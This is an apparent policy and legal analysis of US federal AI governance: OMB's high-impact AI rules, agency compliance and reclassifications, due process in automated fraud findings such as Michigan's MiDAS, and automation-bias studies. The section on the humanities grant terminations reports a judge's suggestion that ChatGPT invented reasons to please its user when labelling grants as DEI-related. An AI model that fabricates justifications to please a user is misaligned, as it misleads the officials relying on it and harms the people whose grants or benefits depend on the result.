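Losing a disaster grant or a Medicare payment clearly meets the second condition, so most disputes are about the first. OMB does not define "principal basis", but it wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the", which suggests that an output can qualify even if the official also had other evidence. It also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But a footnote allows agencies to use AI in a sensitive process without the high-impact label if the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

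The rules cover AI that others use on an agency's behalf, so they should reach the companies that review Medicare treatments under WISeR. They do not cover software that only follows rules written by people. This probably excludes Medicare's automated edits, even though no person takes part in those denials. But OMB considers no system too simple to count as AI. The IRS builds its DIF formula from past audit results, so the formula could qualify whether or not its managers consider it AI.

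### Benefits, fraud and emergency services

OMB presumes 15 categories of AI use to be high-impact. The public benefits category covers deciding requests for critical federal services and benefits, including loans, and deciding whether someone remains eligible. It also covers "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". The healthcare category includes allocating care in public insurance and controlling health-insurance costs.

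OMB lists emergency services under "safety-critical functions", alongside infrastructure, fire safety and traffic control, but does not mention damage assessment. A map used to direct rescue boats would fit this category much better than one used to help an official estimate repair costs.

The presumption that listed uses are high-impact is weaker than it first appears, because OMB introduces the categories as covering AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this means a fraud detector must be a principal basis for a decision, which is the point in dispute, before the presumption applies. If an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact, an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and its reasons, as far as the law allows.

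### The seven minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven practices to each high-impact use:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and the agency must plan how to reduce the risks. If a supplier keeps its model secret, the agency can submit test cases and examine the answers.
2. **An impact assessment.** This document covers the tool's purpose, its benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
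3. **Monitoring.** Staff must keep testing the tool and periodically review it for harm, including harm from changes in the data or in how the agency uses it.
4. **Training.** Operators must receive regular training in interpreting that tool's output.
5. **Human oversight.** The level of oversight must suit the use, and the tool must have a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Remedies or appeals.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency can use its existing appeals process.
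7. **Feedback.** Users and the public must be able to comment on the tool where appropriate.

Testing and monitoring could produce error rates, which fraud programmes rarely have. But OMB sets no maximum error rate and does not require agencies to publish their test results. Agencies must have a plan to stop using a tool that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but they choose that level themselves. An agency could therefore use a tool whose flags are wrong more than half the time and still comply, if it documented the problem and an official accepted the risk.

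The memorandum also gives the public no rights. A clinic that loses its payments because an agency skipped the testing would have to rely on other law to challenge the decision.

### Exceptions for pilots and waivers

An agency does not have to apply the minimum practices to a pilot that is limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer has certified. It must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible, though people suspected of fraud are unlikely to get that choice. OMB does not define "limited", so an agency could invoke the exception for a trial on one county's claims or on a whole state's.

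For other high-impact uses, the chief AI officer can waive a practice after a written risk assessment shows that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must review each waiver every year. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons.

### What OMB required in 2024

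M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, published as OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both memos use the principal-basis test, and they differ more in what they require once a tool meets it.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
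| Who can decide that a presumed use falls outside | The chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Required, with information on any right to appeal | No separate requirement |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required where practicable, except for tools used only against fraud, cyberattacks or crime | Only for pilots, where possible |
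| Differences in accuracy between demographic groups | Agencies must test for them and reduce harmful ones | No specific test, but agencies must assess and monitor effects on civil rights |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

The loss of the notice requirement matters most in benefits and fraud work. In 2024, OMB gave denying benefits and "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as examples of decisions that required notice. Agencies could delay the notice during an active investigation, but an honest supplier would eventually have learned that AI had contributed to the decision. The test for demographic differences might also have prompted agencies to look for disparities like those researchers found in IRS audits.

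It is hard to know how much protection people lost in practice, because the 2024 requirements took effect only four months before OMB replaced them, and some agencies may have had extensions.

The earlier rules also left agencies considerable discretion. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to public comments, OMB acknowledged concern that chief AI officers could waive too much. It added yearly certification and published summaries, which the current rules keep for waivers. It refused to ban any type of AI, including predictive risk systems in law enforcement, because agencies already had to stop using a tool if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. It also declined to extend the rules to states that run federally funded programmes.

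One example in that response shows why OMB judges each use of a program rather than the program itself. A program that summarises text needs different testing for reviewing applications for veterans' benefits than for summarising news articles.

### The personnel office's reading

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gives the fullest official explanation of "principal basis" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, issued on 27 August 2026. OPM consulted OMB, but the guidance's conclusions are not official OMB determinations.

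OPM calls the test for whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision "functional, not formal". An agency should identify what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. The output is a principal basis if officials simply approve what the software produces, even if the procedure includes a human sign-off.

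By this reasoning, OPM concluded that several common hiring uses are generally not high-impact, including screening CVs, summarising candidates and checking a file before a job offer. The official must be able to trace the output to the applicant's documents and must reach a conclusion that would stand without the software. A score that nobody can trace in this way is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if an official certifies it.

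OPM adds two conditions for checks before a job offer. If a flag could remove a candidate, staff must verify it against the original documents, and the absence of a flag cannot replace a required certification. Both conditions would be useful in benefits and fraud work, where wrong flags can delay payments and unflagged cases may get no attention.

### A damage map, a payment suspension and an audit score

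Suppose software produces a map marking 300 houses as destroyed after a hurricane. If a coordinator sends search boats to those streets based only on the map, the map is a principal basis for an action that affects safety. If she also has emergency calls and reports from crews, and would have chosen the same streets without the map, it probably isn't. She may have little other evidence at first, so the same map is more likely to be high-impact on the first day than a week later.

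The Los Angeles fires raised a similar question about household aid, because FEMA could accept its mapping data as proof of a total loss. If AI classified the homes, which FEMA has not made clear, its output was probably a principal basis for awarding the aid. The definition covers decisions that help people as well as those that harm them. This section does not consider how FEMA labels its damage tools in the Homeland Security inventory.

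A label of "intact" can matter as much as one of "destroyed". If staff skip an inspection because of it, the household may never know that software affected its case. OMB recognises this kind of risk and gives the example of a program that "silently declines to take an action". But the minimum practices apply only if the label is a principal basis for a decision, and an agency may not consider a missing inspection a decision.

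A Medicare payment suspension has a material effect, even though it is temporary. OPM treats delaying a job offer as affecting access to employment, and the same reasoning should apply to delaying a clinic's income. Whether the fraud model is a principal basis for the suspension depends on what the reviewers do next. In the catheter example, they could count the claims themselves, call patients and write a finding that does not rely on the model's score. If they instead relied on a high score that nobody could explain, the use would be high-impact under OPM's reading, even if a clinician had signed the suspension.

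CMS officials say that people make every suspension decision, but this does not establish whether the tool is part of the decision. The case files would be useful evidence because they would show whether reviewers recorded reasons of their own. It is also unclear whether a flag that leads only to an investigation has a "significant effect". Most of the laboratories that CMS investigated in its billing campaign kept their payments, but answering investigators may still have taken time and money.

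IRS audit tools differ in whether their output is a principal basis for a decision. The Dependent Database picks tax credit claims for audit and usually triggers a freeze on the credit before an examiner considers the case, so its score is a principal basis for the freeze on almost any reading. The model for mid-sized companies is the least likely to qualify, because employees review the returns it identifies without seeing the scores and judge the risk themselves. For the model that suggests three issues for an individual audit, the answer depends on whether the examiner checks each issue or simply adopts the list. The IRS applied the high-impact label to at least five tools that help select its workload.

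OPM's reading has a weakness when software selects cases, because it covers what justifies a decision about a case but not why that case reached the official. Suppose a model picks 100 returns out of 10,000, and an examiner finds sound reasons to audit 60 of them. Those reasons justify the audits, but the other 9,900 returns went unexamined only because the model didn't pick them. If the model picked one group of taxpayers too often, the pattern would be unfair even if each audit were justified.

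### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact tools or safely stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, and some did not reply.

The Department of Labor reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete.

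Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact, including the Department of Energy for two Microsoft Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Environmental Protection Agency for a records management system. The EPA's one remaining high-impact use in deployment still did not meet all the requirements. The reclassifications may have been correct, since a general office assistant will often have no serious effect on anyone. But reclassifying a tool this way also removes the duty to test it, so the reasons for the change matter.

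The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing. There was no information about an established appeal process for its other two high-impact uses.

The departments of Health and Human Services (which includes CMS), Homeland Security (which includes FEMA), Justice, Commerce and Transportation had not replied to FedScoop or posted updated inventories by the time of its report. They may have had safeguards, but the public could not check. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings said this was no excuse because the deadline was known in advance.

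Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review requirement for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Agencies may have seldom needed waivers because relabelling a tool as not high-impact removed all seven requirements at once.

### Homeland Security's July revision

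Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares it with the January version.

Customs and Border Protection reclassified its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason in the inventory and deleted the safeguard information it had previously supplied. OMB requires a public explanation for this kind of decision, so the entry does not meet the requirement unless the department published its reasons elsewhere.

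The department explained why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to check visa applicants and which includes facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision because the tool served as an advanced search function. This is plausible if officers read the records and reach their own conclusions. However, a search that returns the wrong person's file could still mislead them, and the department described what the tool does but not how officers use the results. A fraud-screening office could give much the same explanation for a system that only "finds" unusual claims.

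Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status without explanation, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It also removed the safeguard entries, all of which were marked "in-progress". Changing a field in a form does not make a tool a limited trial. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated the risk that people in immigration proceedings would abscond on a scale of one to five.

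The department made one change in the other direction, reclassifying the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, as high-impact and supplying information on its safeguards. It marked appeals as not applicable to the tool, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained.

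### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

The same test is at issue in the Small Business Administration's disagreement with its inspector general over its pandemic-loan fraud pilot. The inspector general considers the pilot high-impact, and OMB's list supports that view because the list includes both loans and fraud detection. Managers could still have argued that investigators would examine every flagged loan before anyone acted, but they should have put that argument in writing. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, and its AI governance board had not met.

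Even if the tool was high-impact, the pilot exception might have exempted the agency from the minimum practices if the pilot was limited and the chief AI officer had certified it. But the agency expanded its work with Palantir, which would make it harder to describe the whole effort as a limited pilot.

GAO (2026) found that the agency had paused its use of AI while it revised its policies, apart from seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, so the exception covered the only AI work still under way. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. The inspector general will close them once it has evidence that the agency has acted.

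### The case for lighter rules and the objections

The administration argues that unnecessary procedure keeps useful tools from the public. OMB wants agencies to match safeguards to the expected risk, reduce "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk. OPM makes a similar argument about hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

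This argument is strong for low-risk tools. A full impact assessment for every drafting assistant would take time from staff who could be testing fraud models. Delay can also hurt the people safeguards are meant to protect, such as a family waiting for an inspector after a flood. The administration kept most of the practical safeguards from 2024, as critics acknowledge.

Their main objection concerns tools that influence a decision without formally making it. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that agencies often conclude a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision. He considered the guidance a positive step overall but was troubled that a tool could assess candidates and make recommendations about them without the minimum safeguards.

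OPM's conditions partly address his point, because an official who just repeats the software's recommendation does not meet them. But they depend on agencies being able to tell independent judgement from habitual agreement. An agency that skips testing and monitoring because it believes its staff are checking the output may never collect the evidence that they are not. OPM tells agencies to revisit a decision if audits show that the review is not working, but this helps only if agencies carry out the audits.

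Bowman's objection, as he told FedScoop, is that "the file gets thinner" when Homeland Security decides that a system is less risky than it first thought. A downgrade should require more explanation than keeping the original label, because it removes the safeguards that could reveal a mistaken downgrade. Publishing a short account of what staff do with each output would take far less work than applying all seven practices, so agencies could meet Bowman's objection without giving up the lighter rules.

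## What does the law require before aid is refused or a payment is stopped?

The public cannot enforce OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI, so a household or clinic that wants to contest an automated decision must rely on older law, mainly the Constitution's due process clauses and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Both apply whatever tool an agency uses, and neither bans risk scores. They usually require the agency to tell people what it has decided and why, but it can often stop payment before hearing an objection.

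### Notice, reasons and a hearing

The Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to take a person's property without due process of law. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles everyone who meets its conditions to receive it.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to hold a hearing before it cut off a family's welfare payments, because a family with no other income could go hungry while it waited for an appeal. The state also had to give its reasons in advance, let the family question hostile witnesses, and have an impartial official decide the case based on the evidence from the hearing.

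Six years later, the Court refused to extend that rule to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped. The ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
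3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost because he could get a hearing after his payments stopped and would receive all the missing money if he won, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge* explains. The Court also thought disability decisions rested mostly on medical reports, which it considered fairly reliable. A fraud finding, by contrast, depends on whether the person meant to deceive, which is rarely clear from a file.

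### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud without most of these protections. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' records with data from employers and government agencies. In what the agency called "auto-adjudication", the software flagged a claim, sent a questionnaire, decided whether there was fraud, issued the notice and began collecting money. A December 2020 court order in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), available on Justia, describes these steps and notes that staff could do some of them instead.

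According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling, MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned some. Suppose a cook works through January, loses her job, and claims benefits in February and March. She truthfully reports no pay for those weeks, but her employer's records show wages for the quarter, so MiDAS would find that she committed fraud.

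The questionnaire gave her little chance to explain. It was multiple choice, and she had ten days to answer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but did not tell her why the system had flagged her. The software then applied logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then rules, under which certain answers led to a fraud finding. Failing to reply also led to a fraud finding, according to the 2023 appeals opinion published by FindLaw. The agency sent the questionnaires to online accounts, which people had little reason to check once they had found work.

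Michigan charged penalties of four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country, and the agency took money from wages and tax refunds, Government Technology reported. Federal law requires notice and 60 days to present evidence before a state takes a federal tax refund for this kind of debt. Michelle Davison, who sued, learned of the finding against her only when the IRS wrote that her refund had been taken, according to a court opinion in the Caselaw Access Project.

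Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Government Technology reported that records showed officials should have known about data problems more than a year earlier. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, the state upheld only 8% of the fraud findings, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so that figure alone does not establish the error rate for everyone accused.

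The agency's own reviews covered people who had not appealed. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reported the first review, which produced the well-known 93% figure. MIRS News Service reported the final results.

| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Fully automated, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
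| Flagged by the software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the final review | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The 93% reversal rate covers the first batch, and 85% is the better figure for all the fully automated findings. If the final total includes that first batch, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining findings. Findings from cases sent to an investigator were reversed far less often, but 44% is still a very high rate, and investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

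A reversal means that the agency could not support its accusation of fraud. The person may still have received too much money by mistake. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 5% of one group of reversals involved no overpayment. It owed refunds in only 13% of those cases, partly because it had often collected nothing on the penalty. By August 2017 the agency had completed its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

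The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. By May, employees were investigating cases and making the fraud determinations themselves.

### The lawsuits

In the federal case, people whose benefits the agency had ended sued three contractors and 19 agency employees. The appeals court held in 2019 that, on the facts they alleged, the plaintiffs had a clear right to adequate notice and a hearing before losing their property. But in 2023 it concluded that the remaining plaintiffs had failed to show what they needed to about the procedures, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

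The state case, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went better for the claimants. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under its constitution. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That is an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The settlement came more than eight years after the agency switched off auto-adjudication.

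### The Mathews test on one claimant

Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a claimant named Martin who kept a part-time job while receiving unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported her actual pay for each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud.

Suppose she earned $100 in the first week and $300 in the second. She would have reported $200 for each. Her total would be correct, but she would seem to have hidden $100 in the second week.

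Her private interest was strong. Someone on unemployment benefits has already lost work, and if the state demanded $2,000 back, it would add an $8,000 penalty.

The risk of error was very high, since the agency later reversed 85% of findings like hers. Simply listing the weeks and the two sets of figures in the first notice would have helped a great deal, because Martin could then have sent her payslips. Instead, she learned the details of the accusation only at the end of a case that took a year and a half.

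The state had an interest in recovering money cheaply, but having an employee spend an hour on each of the 40,195 automated findings, at $50 an hour, would have cost about $2 million, a tenth of the refunds the state later announced. Speed also mattered less for recovering money already paid than for stopping the next payment.

All three factors favour telling Martin about the mismatch and having a person consider her answer before the state imposed a penalty. She might not have needed a full hearing with witnesses at that point, because a letter and a telephone call could probably have settled the matter. The answer would change if the agency only paused one week's payment, erred in one case in 1,000, and repaid everything it had wrongly held, because it could then more easily justify acting first.

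### Which safeguards were missing?

| Stage | What Michigan did | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Treated a mismatch in income as a sign of fraud | Tests on past cases with known outcomes |
| Notice | Sent an online questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion | A letter listing the weeks and figures in dispute |
| Finding | Let an answer or a missed deadline establish fraud | A person to look for evidence of intent |
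| Collection | Took wages and tax refunds from people who might not know of the finding | A hearing, or proof that the person had received notice |
| Monitoring | Kept the system running despite signs of data problems | A rule to stop when appeals overturned most findings |

OMB's minimum practices would address most of these gaps. They might not cover a federal copy of MiDAS, though, because the court's description of its logic trees suggests that much of the system only followed rules written by people. Due process would still apply to such a system.

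Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with income data. From 2016 the government spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully claimed benefits. The government then expected the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. Robodebt shows that a method can be easy to explain and check and still not be a valid basis for a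 debt.

### Medicare, disaster aid and tax audits

A federal agency's duties before it acts depend heavily on the programme.

| | Medicare suspension for suspected fraud | FEMA refusal of household aid | IRS audit of a tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person learns of it | Often after payments have stopped | When the decision letter arrives | When the audit letter arrives, usually with the credit frozen |
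| First way to object | Written rebuttal, normally within 15 days | Appeal within 60 days | Documents sent to the examiner |
| Who considers it | CMS or its contractor | FEMA | The IRS |
| Outside review | No appeal of the suspension itself | Limited review by the courts | Tax Court, before the IRS can formally charge the extra tax |

Medicare providers start from the weakest position. Under the Affordable Care Act, CMS can suspend payments over a "credible allegation of fraud" unless it has good cause not to. *CMS's New Payment Suspension Authority*, a summary by the law firm Taft, explains that CMS could previously suspend payments only for a limited time, on reliable evidence of overpayment, while the newer power allows much longer suspensions. A suspension can cut off most of a provider's income, which gives CMS leverage in settlement talks.

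The allegation can come from a software flag. In a template letter to suspended providers, CMS says that an allegation can come from any source, including "claims data mining", and that it gave no warning because a warning would put more Medicare money at risk. The allegation must have "indicia of reliability", or signs that it can be trusted, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fraud Charge Can Lead to Suspension of Medicare Payments*.

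CMS or its contractor must consult HHS's inspector general and, where appropriate, the Justice Department before acting on suspected fraud. CMS remains responsible for the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Suspended Without a Net* explains. These consultations do not include the provider.

The provider can then send a rebuttal, but this does not delay the suspension. Under *42 CFR 405.375*, the contractor must answer with "specific findings" and an explanation. The provider can't appeal the result, though it can appeal later if CMS decides that it was overpaid. In the catheter example, an honest supplier could send the contract showing that it had taken over a competitor's customers. The contract would go to the organisation that had just suspended the supplier's payments, and the supplier would still have to pay its own suppliers and staff.

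Courts have often held that providers have no property right to money the government withholds during a fraud investigation, so the Mathews test may not help them. The case for withholding payment without warning is strongest against a sham company that could empty its bank account overnight, and weaker against a long-established clinic.

Households refused disaster aid are in a different position because FEMA usually hasn't started paying them, and due process protects an entitlement more firmly than a hope of receiving aid. Courts have disagreed about whether FEMA's programmes create an entitlement. In 2006 a federal judge ruled, in *ACORN v. FEMA*, that the agency had ended Hurricane Katrina survivors' housing aid with letters too vague to let them appeal properly. Two years later, in *Ridgely v. FEMA*, an appeals court set aside an order protecting rental aid because the survivors had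 not established a property right to it. Federal disaster law also bars lawsuits over many of FEMA's discretionary decisions. A refused household therefore depends mainly on FEMA's own appeal process and on a letter listing the missing evidence.

Taxpayers have the strongest right to a decision from outside the agency. If the IRS denies a credit after an audit, the taxpayer generally has 90 days to take the case to Tax Court before the IRS can formally charge the tax. The court decides whether the person owes the money and normally does not consider why the IRS chose the return, so a grandmother who proves that her grandson lives with her can win without knowing anything about the Dependent Database.

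But the credit would stay frozen while she waited for that ruling. Federal law also bars lawsuits to stop the IRS from assessing or collecting a tax, so a group of taxpayers would struggle to challenge the selection software in court. Each taxpayer can contest their own result, but the IRS can keep using the same software to select others.

### Can an official rely on a score that nobody can explain?

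The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside federal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the data to its decision. Courts judge the decision on the reasons the agency had at the time, and the agency's lawyers can't supply new ones later.

These rules require an explanation of the decision, not of the model. In the catheter example, an official who has counted the claims and called patients can write a reasoned decision even if nobody can explain the model's score.

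If her only reason is the score, she has little to put in the notice, and the supplier has nothing specific to answer. She would also struggle to make the "specific findings" required after a rebuttal. If the agency had measured the tool's precision, she could cite a good record, such as 95 correct out of 100 randomly checked cases, as some evidence that the score is reliable. That record would still not explain why CMS thought the supplier had cheated.

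Courts are much less likely to intervene when an agency uses a score only to decide whom to investigate, because opening an investigation is usually not a final decision that someone can challenge. This leaves the same gap as OPM's reading of "principal basis", which also does not cover how software selects cases.

Gilman, in a Harvard law journal article on welfare fraud algorithms, argues that due process, privacy law and anti-discrimination law do not adequately protect the people these systems affect. The Michigan case partly supports this view. The wrong was recognised in law, but only after people had lost wages and tax refunds. The more urgent problem was the lack of protection before the state acted, which a new right to sue afterwards would not have solved.

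### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A 2026 ruling applied some of these principles to AI, though the case concerned federal grants rather than benefits. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled the terminations unlawful in May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

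Justin Fox, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with a yes or no and a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how the chatbot interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

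Fox put the answers into the spreadsheets used to choose grants for termination. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that the answers came from ChatGPT. He objected that some of the reasons made no sense, but Fox and a colleague rejected his recommendation. The termination letters carried McDonald's name, although he had neither written nor sent them.

McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that the Department of Government Efficiency had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act or rule that using AI is unlawful in itself. She suggested, based on ChatGPT's answers rather than a test, that it may have invented reasons to please its user. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors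 Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The dispute over evidence may matter more for other AI cases. A court reviewing an agency's decision under the Act needs the whole record, including material that officials considered indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search further, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. A household refused aid or a clinic whose payments were suspended would rarely have the lawyers to force such a search.

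### Which AI materials must agencies keep?

People can obtain this evidence only if the agency has kept it. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Under this guidance, using an AI tool does not automatically create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in making a decision, shared it, or put it into its own systems.

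Under this test, a fraud score saved in a case file and used to suspend a clinic would very probably be a record. So would Fox's spreadsheets, which he sent to the acting chairman. Prompts are records if staff save them in an agency system and share them or use them for official work. Models and code that an agency or its contractor writes for government use are also records, but an unmodified commercial product such as ChatGPT is not. An agency might therefore keep a chatbot's answer but be unable to reproduce it after the company changes the model.

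Under National Archives guidance, AI results that an agency never acts on are probably not records. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious and it answers no. She rewords the question, gets a yes, and puts only the second answer in the file. She could probably discard the first answer, even though it would help the claimant.

Agencies can also delete an "intermediary" record, which staff use to create another record, as soon as the later one exists. If an agency put a risk score in this category, it could delete the score after an employee wrote a summary of the case, perhaps before a household's 60 days to appeal had run out. Under the guidance, each agency decides what counts as a record, and legal obligations may require it to keep the score longer. An agency that expects appeals should therefore save the score, the data behind it, the model version and the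 reviewer's reasons together at the time of the decision.

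## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes, but in several experiments wrong advice also led people into errors they would have avoided alone. An official who accepts a wrong score too easily can still write down sound reasons for the decision. OMB's oversight rules and OPM's reading of "principal basis" both rely on someone noticing when a flag or damage label is wrong, but federal agencies disclose little about how often reviewers do.

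### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads reviewers to make errors of commission, such as suspending an honest supplier because its score is high even though a contract explains the jump in billing, and errors of omission, such as never looking at a fraudulent hospice because no model flagged it.

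People can also trust software too little, rejecting its advice even when the evidence clearly shows that it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on child-welfare screening, argues that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to trust software too much or too little. It cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, and fraud review often involves both.

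### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers who work with federal benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles for an experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (2026). Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the food assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors commonly find in SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

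Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were right, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the average to 57%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports a 40% gain, roughly the relative increase from 49% to 70%.

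That average doesn't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 questions | 18.5% | 38% | 72.9% |

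Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered alone. On questions of medium difficulty, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did no better than random guessing, which would score 20% to 25%.

These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. It breaks even when its right suggestions add as many correct answers as its wrong ones remove:

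break-even accuracy = (score with no suggestion − score with a wrong one) ÷ (score with a right one − score with a wrong one)

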